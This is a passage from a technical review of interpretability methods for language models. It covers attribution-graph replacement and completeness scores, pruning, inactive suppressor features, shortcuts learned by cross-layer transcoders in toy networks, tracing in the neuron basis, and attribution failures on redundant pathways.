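The problem also occurs with ordinary prompts. The joint Neuronpedia review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others reports that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Error nodes, missing attention circuits and the size of the graphs all contributed to the failures.

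### How the two scores are calculated

To measure how much an output depends on error nodes, we need to count indirect routes as well as direct ones. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide it by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges entering the same node. In the resulting matrix A, the entry A_{v,u} is the share of node v's input that comes directly from node u.

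The strength of a path is the product of its shares. Multiplying A by itself adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The total influence over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots.$$

Edges only run forwards through the network, so the series ends after the longest path. Multiplying out (I − A)(I + A + A² + ⋯) leaves only I, because every other term cancels. Therefore I + B is the inverse of I − A, and

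$$B = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

In a small example graph, the output gets 0.6 of its input from a feature and 0.4 from an error node. The feature gets 0.5 of its input from a token and 0.5 from a second error node.

| Node | Direct influence on the output | Influence through the feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| Token | – | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| First error node | 0.40 | – | 0.40 |
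| Second error node | – | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so if we trace any path back far enough it ends at one of them. Their influences sum to 1. The replacement score is the part that belongs to tokens,

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{t,u} = 0.30,$$

where t is the output. For the completeness score, let c_v be the share of node v's input that comes from tokens and features. The score is the average of c_v over the output and the features, weighted by influence, with a weight of 1 for the output itself:

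$$\text{completeness} = \frac{c_t + \sum_{v} B_{t,v}\,c_v}{1 + \sum_{v} B_{t,v}} = \frac{0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.6} \approx 0.56.$$

The scores differ because completeness averages over nodes, while replacement multiplies along paths. The completeness score counts all of the 0.6 that the output receives from the feature, although half of the feature's own input is unexplained. In a chain where every node receives 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.9 at any length, while replacement falls to 0.81 after two steps and 0.48 after seven.

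Path length can also explain most of the gap between the replacement scores that Ameisen and colleagues reported for one prompt. The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37, although their completeness scores were similar (0.80 and 0.78). In a uniform chain, these pairs of scores would correspond to about 2.2 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 4.0 for the per-layer ones. On a different prompt, the team measured average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7. The cross-layer transcoder may therefore have a higher replacement score mainly because its paths are shorter.

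### Absolute weights and cancelling effects

Taking absolute values keeps the shares between 0 and 1, but it discards the direction of each effect. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one token, −9 from another and +1 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 2, and would be 1 without the error node. But the absolute weights are 10, 9 and 1, so 95% of the feature's input counts as explained in the completeness calculation.

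The opposite can also happen. If two error nodes contribute +5 and −5 and a token contributes +2, the errors cancel and the token accounts for the whole pre-activation, but the calculation counts only 2/12 of the input, or 17%, as explained.

Similarly, if a token raises the output through one feature and lowers it equally through another, its net effect is zero, but B adds the magnitudes of the two paths. A node with high influence may also work against the output the graph is meant to explain. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but this would remove suppression from the calculation.

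Influence still helps identify which features interact. On 20 prompts, the team ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between influence and the size of the change was 0.72. Influence also predicted the effect of ablation on the model's output better than direct edge weights did. However, the feature-to-feature comparison used absolute changes, so it could not detect an influence with the wrong sign.

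### What pruning removes

An attribution graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. The default pruning method ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total. It then ranks the remaining edges by multiplying each edge's share by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the top edges that account for 98%. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

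The scores can measure what pruning costs if we count the removed nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give these results for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes about three quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17, even though each removed node had little influence on its own. Unlike reconstruction error, this loss can be reversed by raising the threshold. Nodes whose attributions were never calculated are harder to check. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* attributes only to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

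How one counts the removed nodes also affects the score. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe a method that adds a removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. If the feature contributed +2 to some later node and the error contributed −2, the two would cancel, and that part of the error would not count toward the score.

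Influence is also a poor guide to which features determine a particular answer. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) studied the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in the model Gemma-2-2B. The software sorted 458 features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin", and the resulting graph scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A handmade graph with only 21 features scored 0.70 and 0.30.

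Birardi and Paulo then took the same question about each of the other 49 states, suppressed the features for that state and amplified the features from the Dallas prompt. The model's answer changed to Austin for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the hand-picked features, so the much lower scores made little difference. When they chose features by influence alone, the answer changed for at most 6 states, even with about 100 features per attempt.

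A likely explanation is that many influential features are generic. Lindsey, Gurnee and their co-authors observe that in arithmetic prompts, many features represent only that the text is about numbers, and others make the model more likely to output some number. These features are necessary for the model's answer, but they don't explain which number it outputs. Circuit-tracing papers often deliberately omit them from simplified diagrams, which is why Ameisen and colleagues did not score those diagrams.

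### Better reconstruction does not always mean a better score

Zhuo and colleagues tested whether a more accurate transcoder produces more complete graphs. They compared four ways of deciding which features are active:

- *JumpReLU* gives each feature its own threshold, and a penalty during training limits how many features exceed it.
- *Per-Layer TopK* keeps the 10 strongest features in each of the model's 36 layers.
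- *Cross-Layer TopK*, the new method, keeps the 360 strongest features across all layers, so harder layers can have more.
- *Cross-Layer BatchTopK* shares one budget across all the tokens in a training batch, then uses fixed thresholds after training.

All four were cross-layer transcoders with the same number of features, and the graph scores are averages over the same 100 prompts.

| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
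|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK did best on all three measures. Compared with Per-Layer TopK, it reduced unexplained variance by only about half a percentage point but raised the replacement score by 0.04. It did this by moving active features from the last layers to the middle ones. Reconstruction improved by 1.3–1.6 points in layers 15–19 and got worse in the last nine. Perhaps the middle layers matter more to the graph because more paths run through them, but the experiment did not test this.

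JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the score to its 452 active features, which provide more paths that avoid error nodes. A graph can therefore score higher by having more features, which someone then has to interpret.

The Neuronpedia review reports similar mismatches. Adding a linear shortcut from a transcoder's input to its output reduced reconstruction error in GPT-2 but generally did not improve replacement scores. The researchers suspect that the shortcut passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the shortcut contributes counts toward reconstruction, but only the part that comes from earlier features counts toward the replacement score.

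They also fine-tuned transcoders so that GPT-2 would make the same predictions with all of them in place as without them. The behaviour became more faithful, as the divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs became slightly less complete, as the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

Scores are even harder to compare across studies. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders explained 70–80% of the variance. Those of Zhuo and colleagues explained about the same share, but their best replacement score was 0.617, on different models and prompts.

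*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measured both scores for the same model on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and found that they rose with length, though it is unclear why. A difference of a few hundredths between scores therefore means little unless the prompts are the same.

### Features that matter because they are inactive

An inactive feature contributes nothing to later nodes, so the graph leaves it out by default. This is usually convenient, since a transcoder may have tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt. But a model's answer can depend on a feature being suppressed.

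Suppose a feature makes the model decline to answer, and it receives an input of +4 on every question. On a question about a famous person, another feature contributes −6. This brings the first feature's pre-activation to −2, so it stays inactive and the model answers. Without the suppression, the pre-activation would be 4 and the model might decline. The graph for the answer contains neither the inactive feature nor the edge that suppressed it, yet both of the graph's scores could still be a perfect 1.

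Lindsey, Gurnee and their co-authors found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognize, it apologizes and says it cannot find a record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this apology. They seem to be active by default, because they receive input from features that respond to almost any question in the chat format. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features.

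To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, and the model named an apparently random sport (in one case, chess). Inhibiting those features on the Jordan question sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline to answer, and the other interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

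The same circuit may explain a real error. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline. The model seems to have answered because it recognized the name, although it did not have the answer. A graph that traced only the title would show why the model chose that paper but not why it answered instead of declining.

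An active suppressor is easier to find if the feature it suppresses is also in the graph, because a negative edge connects them. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to a diffusion model, which generates its output by gradually removing noise. On prompts about dogs, the graph contained a feature that seems to suppress features for cats. To switch from one animal to the other, the researchers had to change both the animal's features and the feature that suppressed the alternative.

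### Contrastive prompts and their limits

Ameisen and colleagues address missing inactive features by comparing two similar prompts that lead to different behaviour. They add to each prompt's graph the features that are active only on the other prompt. Although an inactive feature has no outgoing effect, its pre-activation is still a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, so we can see what suppressed it. In the example above, adding the inactive feature would reveal the +4 and the −6.

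Comparing prompts requires a good guess about what the model might otherwise have done. The Batkin question reveals the features that make the model decline, but not features that are inactive on both questions. The prompts may also differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour, so researchers need interventions to check which of the listed features matter.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that removing one other feature would activate them. They had not developed this into a method, and the Neuronpedia review lists how to find important suppressive edges as an open question.

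Two apparent alternatives do not solve the problem. Researchers can use the software library described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) to explain the difference between two possible next tokens. This shows which active features favour one token over the other, but still leaves out the inactive features. Researchers can also study the weights between features across many prompts. They often keep only pairs of features that are active together, to remove weights that never have an effect. But if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so this filter removes the connection that matters.

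### Labels that are broader than the features

The scores also don't depend on how we label the features, so swapping the labels "Texas" and "basketball" in a graph would change neither score. In practice, labels are usually too coarse rather than completely wrong, and Ameisen and colleagues regard the mismatch between labels and features as another major source of error.

Feature labels are easy to check in arithmetic, because one can test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. The team initially labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because it was active in texts where the next number ended in 5. Testing showed that it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Both descriptions cover 36 + 59, but only the first covers 37 + 58. The team made many mistakes like this when labelling from text examples alone, and expects labels for less structured subjects, such as refusals,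 to be worse.

Labels for output features can be too broad in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. A feature labelled "say 'during'" therefore promotes that word only in some contexts, and the label does not specify which.

Grouping features loses more detail. The group for Michael Jordan in one graph includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The researchers kept it because its response to the name was relevant on that prompt, but the group's label would mislead someone who used it to predict the feature's behaviour on other prompts.

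Comparing prompts can help here too. Birardi and Paulo's software runs each feature on four or five variations of the original prompt before labelling it. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was active on the word "is", which suggests that it detects that word. On the variations, it was active on several different words, each followed by "capital", so the software labelled it "say capital".

When the researchers used such labels to change the model's answers, they succeeded for 72.8% of pairs of US states but only 18.9% of pairs of paintings, where the model had to name the painter. It is unclear whether the labels, the graphs or the transcoder caused the failures. Birardi and Paulo suggest adding near-misses, which are prompts that differ from the original in one respect that the model might confuse. A prompt such as 37 + 58 would have exposed the mistaken arithmetic label. But someone has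 to think of the right near-miss, and most subjects have no complete list of cases to try.

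## Can a replacement model skip steps that the original model takes?

A transcoder can reproduce every output of the layers it replaces but compute them differently. An attribution graph built from it would have no error nodes and perfect replacement and completeness scores, but would give some of the credit to steps the original model never takes. Researchers have demonstrated this in two toy networks whose mechanisms are known exactly. The transcoder added a feature that the original network lacks in one case and left out a step in the other.

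### A feature the network does not have

The toy network in Olah's note on mechanistic faithfulness returns the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU neurons per input do this exactly, one for positive values and one for negative values:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds the same two features per input.

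Olah then mixed in many copies of one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder also learned a *datapoint feature*, which activates on p and outputs p:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature's activation on p is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, so it correctly outputs (1, 1, 1) for the first three inputs. The network's own mechanism needs three active features to produce the same output, so the sparsity penalty is lower with this single feature. The transcoder's ordinary features for these inputs rotated so that they no longer activate on p.

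Datapoint features form only with both repetition and pressure towards sparsity. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity pressure, and found that their product determined whether these features formed. This is a concern for language models because the text used to train transcoders contains many repeated passages.

If the network had memorized p, a datapoint feature would be a correct description of it. But this network treats p like any other input. The difference shows up when we change one input slightly. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's first output rises to 1.1 and the other two stay at 1. With the datapoint feature, all three rise to 1.1. For the first three inputs, the Jacobians (the tables of slopes) at p are

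$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An attribution for the first output would therefore give credit to x₂ and x₃, which have no effect on it.

### Penalizing the wrong slopes

Since the slopes reveal the problem, Olah proposes adding the difference between them to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}} \rVert_F^2.$$

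This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two tables, or 6 in the example. The full Jacobian of a real layer can have millions of entries, so Olah estimates the penalty by comparing the effects of both tables on random vectors v:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, K\,\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\,v \rVert_2^2,$$

where K is a constant that depends on how one draws v. Ordinary backpropagation can compute this cheaply.

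In the toy network, *Jacobian matching* removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three repeated inputs stayed slightly rotated. Olah presents it as a sign that the problem is solvable, not as a finished method. One weakness is that a feature with large weights and a very negative bias can contribute large slopes while barely active, so a penalty on the size of activations barely penalizes it. Using a penalty closer to a count of active features reduces this problem.

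Superposition also makes it hard to know how closely a transcoder should match the original layer's Jacobian. Suppose a layer spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts. When this concept is active, we would expect the Jacobian to have one strong direction for it and nine weak ones for the other concepts. The weak directions are only side effects of sharing neurons, but a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce them too, so the best match is an imperfect one.

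Current transcoders are far from matching the Jacobians of the MLPs they replace. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. The features that nearly copy single neurons reached about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05.

### A step that disappears

Olah notes that a per-layer transcoder can differ only so much from the original model, because it has to predict each layer's output from that layer's real input in a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that must agree on the contents of memory after every operation are probably the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained because its first-layer features can write directly to a later layer's output. It can therefore produce that output without using anything the layers in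 between computed.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons,

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1), \end{aligned}$$

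and the second layer has one:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1. If a and b are equal, both e and f are 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and g + h does the same for c and d. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. The 16 possible inputs fall into four groups:

| a XOR b | c XOR d | Inputs | e + f | g + h | i |
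|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True | False | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False | True | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False | False | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the inputs for which the whole expression is true, and set the intermediate values and the final output together. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and canceled the corresponding values.

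We can write a simplified version of the shortcut by hand. The neuron ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Adding three similar neurons, one for each of the other true cases, gives the correct i for every input in a single step.

The shortcut and the original network respond differently to an intervention. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), setting e to zero in the original network changes i from 1 to 0. In the shortcut, i stays at 1 because nothing connects e to i. An attribution graph based on the shortcut would show edges from the four inputs to the answer and none from the XORs.

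A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network did not have this error. Its second-layer features took input only from e, f, g and h, and activated only when the whole expression was true.

### Why an extra decoder is almost free

A sparsity penalty can fail to discourage shortcuts, even though shallow networks usually need many more neurons than deep ones to compute the same function. The penalty applies only to active features, and a cross-layer transcoder needs some active features in the first layer anyway to reconstruct that layer's output. Once a feature is active, it can also write to later layers with little added penalty. On a true input, the original network has three active neurons, one for each XOR and one in the second layer, while the lookup table has one active feature.

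A TopK transcoder limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize additional decoders. Other transcoders also penalize the length of a feature's decoder vector, but they usually measure the length of all its decoders joined into one vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joint length is √N. One feature writing to four layers therefore has a penalized length of 2, while four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total of 4.

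The penalty often passes through a tanh function, which levels off at 1 and makes the reduction in the penalty even larger. With the constant of 4 that Shabalin and Piotrowski used, a feature with activation 1 and decoder length 1 has a penalty of tanh(4) ≈ 0.9993. Doubling the decoder length adds less than 0.001.

The ICML paper suggests, without having tested it, measuring each decoder's length separately and adding the results, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is about N. Another researcher tried this while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh may be responsible, since it would flatten the new penalty too.

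A second suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. A feature could still skip steps within that window, but not across the whole model. In an 80-layer model, a five-layer window would also cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

If the training objective favours shortcuts, cross-layer transcoders for language models should rely heavily on early features. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, also trained jointly, had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

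The team then built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on a mixture of memorized texts, handwritten prompts and ordinary sentences from the internet. For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. The total grew roughly in proportion to depth with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder.

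Both results are consistent with the theory, but also with a cross-layer transcoder that works as intended. If a concept persists through ten layers, such a transcoder should represent it once, in the layer where it first appears, and this alone would shift features and credit towards the early layers. The Gemma comparison is also weakened because different groups trained the two transcoders, so cross-layer decoders were not the only difference between them.

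In two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the original computation. However, a concept that several layers of the original model compute together would not resemble a single neuron either.

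The most detailed case concerns the MIT licence, a short software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features together produce this answer. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. According to this graph, the model uses general grammar and adds a memorized correction.

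The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the present-tense group. Its main features connect almost directly to features in the first two layers, most of which identify particular tokens or are active nearly everywhere. This graph suggests that the model simply looks up the memorized text.

To check that the present-tense features are general, the team generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features activated where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Steering the features with a modest negative strength changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention on an invented licence shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

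This is reasonable evidence that Gemma-2-2B has a general step that the cross-layer graph omits, but it is much weaker than the evidence from the Boolean network, where the researchers wrote the weights themselves and know that the second layer uses the XORs. Nobody knows the true mechanism for the licence. The team accepts that the model might use a lookup table, in which case the intermediate steps exist only in the per-layer transcoders. Olah's datapoint feature shows that single-layer transcoders can also add things that the original model lacks. The team mentions, without explanation, that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorized sequences, so a licence may be an unusually difficult test.

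### Does a skipped step matter if the predictions are right?

In an online discussion of this work, one reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and asked the team to test the toy transcoder on inputs other than +1 and −1. The simplified shortcut fails such a test on the input (3, 0, 0, 0). The original network computes e = 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 and then i = 2 − 1 = 1. None of the four shortcut neurons activates, because their largest sum is 3 − 3 = 0, so the shortcut returns 0.

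The researchers liked the idea of the test but replied that faithfulness requires more than agreement on unfamiliar inputs. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but an explanation of how one works would still be wrong about the other.

Whether that matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict a model's answers could use either method of multiplication. But researchers often use attribution graphs to decide which internal feature to remove or amplify, or to check whether a model carries out the reasoning it writes down. For those purposes, a graph with the wrong steps is misleading even if it always predicts the model's answer.

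Another reader pointed out that a single layer can solve the Boolean task, and thought the licence example might show only that the transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the original network still uses two steps, and a transcoder is supposed to show how the model solved the task. They also argued that the missing feature is not an accident, because the training objective rewards leaving out features in the middle layers. The Boolean network is evidence for that incentive, but the licence example alone can't establish whether it often leads to missing steps in language models. The researchers said they were working on further cases.

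### When merging layers is the right description

Researchers built cross-layer transcoders because many apparent steps only repeat earlier ones. The chain of seven similar features that Ameisen and colleagues found on the Copenhagen prompt may be an example. If the later layers only strengthen a signal that is already present, the seven nodes lengthen the graph without representing anything new, and the cross-layer transcoder's merged version is arguably the better explanation.

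This is hard to tell apart from a case like the Boolean network, because a cross-layer transcoder can represent both in the same way. The ICML paper proposes comparing the directions the layers write in. If one layer writes in a direction almost perpendicular to the next layer's output, as with the XORs and the final answer, it has computed something new for the next layer to transform. If both write in nearly the same direction, the second may just be amplifying the first layer's output.

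The paper also proposes a causal test that blocks what one layer passes to the next while leaving the rest of the model alone. The behaviour should survive if the layers contribute independently to the same concept, but fail if the later layer needs an intermediate result. If the layers form a chain of amplifiers, the result could fall in between, because blocking one link would weaken the signal without changing what it means. For Copenhagen, a merged feature could correctly identify the concept the model uses but misrepresent how many layers the model takes to build it up.

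Practical tests of cross-layer transcoders have been partly encouraging. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied them to GPT-2's ability to compare numbers and concluded that the transcoders could find interesting structure with little supervision. It also found hints that different kinds of sparse models break mechanisms down differently.

### Tracing the original neurons

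One way to avoid invented features is to trace the model's own neurons. Researchers had largely given up on this because neurons seemed too polysemantic and circuits made of them too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier comparisons wrongly measured the MLP's output, which already mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Using the activations of individual neurons instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

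The team also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that holds attention patterns, normalization factors and gates fixed. They tested both changes on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons and setting the rest to their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and averaging only those 200 removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

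Arora and colleagues also traced the two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 with high attributions and sorted the 23 into six groups, including "Texas" and "say Austin". Steering each group changed the model's top answer, except for the "state" group. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

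Tracing neurons removes the reconstruction error, but not the other omissions. RelP still attributes nothing to the computation that formed the attention patterns. Picking 23 neurons by hand is severe pruning, but the full set of connections is far too large to read. In the verb experiments, reaching over 80% of the model's original preference took about 100,000 edges.

### Reconstruction and replacement can come apart

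Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders more directly. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128 per token, and set the rest to zero. They then measured *reconstruction* quality, which is how closely the result matches each MLP's output, and *replacement* quality, which is how closely the model's predictions match the original's when every MLP has been replaced.

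Without correction, the pruned neurons did badly on both reconstruction and replacement quality. After the researchers trained a linear map to adjust each layer's pruned output, the neurons had better replacement quality than transcoders but much worse reconstruction. Adding more terms to the correction improved reconstruction but not replacement quality. So part of what a transcoder learns makes its outputs more accurate in ways that barely affect the model's predictions.

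The comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to match the model's predictions. Transcoder training usually rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. In the Neuronpedia review's GPT-2 experiment, fine-tuning transcoders on predictions also improved their replacement quality.

An experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 8B avoids this problem because it intervenes on the original model. Earlier researchers had traced much of the model's addition to 28 neurons in one layer, and zeroing them reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same directions as those neurons. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, while subtracting only the 63 that closely match a neuron reduced it to 75.2%. Subtracting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and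 Piotrowski regard those 24 as products of incomplete training, but the gap between 75.2% and 30.6% suggests that they matter in combination with the other 63.

Transcoder features represent narrow concepts better than single neurons do. For 1,500 common two-word phrases such as "social security", the researchers picked the transcoder feature that best detected each phrase in Gemma 3 4B. In 75.6% of cases, the text that activated this feature most strongly contained the phrase. For single neurons, the figure was close to zero. Neurons are also less consistent when weakly active. Their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but activations sampled from their whole range were harder to interpret.

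### Are neurons understandable after all?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, takes the case for neurons much further, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (each neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

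Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that extend a concept step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job, and the essay warns against treating it as precise.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more specific tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Random texts are an easy comparison, though,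 and many overly broad descriptions would pass the same test.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two questions with little in common, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the name "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

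Even if most neurons are understandable, a model may use too many of them for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The circuits of 200 neurons could be much smaller because they only had to preserve a preference between two verb forms while every other neuron stayed at its average. A circuit that small leaves out nearly all the neurons needed to preserve everything the model predicts about the next token.

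## Why do attribution methods miss redundant pathways?

Attribution methods often give a component no credit when another can do the same job. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to produce an answer, as in an OR gate. The output is 1 with both heads active, stays at 1 if either one is removed, and drops to 0 only if both are removed. Ablating one head at a time therefore gives both a score of zero.

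Gradients fail in the same way. We can write the gate as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where a and b are the outputs of the two heads. This function is flat at a = b = 1, like the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, so neither head gets any credit. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value do better with a baseline of zero, giving each head ½, because they also include cases in which the other head is absent.

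Even Shapley values can mislead. Suppose the second head is instead a backup that outputs 0 while the first head works and 1 when the first is removed. Removing either head or both has the same result as in the previous case, so the Shapley values are still ½ each, although the second head contributes nothing on the actual prompt.

### Three gates and two ways to test them

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues sort the connections in a circuit into three types of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They illustrate the gates with two heads that each output 1 when active, except in the ADDER gate, where the second outputs 1.5.

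| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first active | 0 | 1 | 1 |
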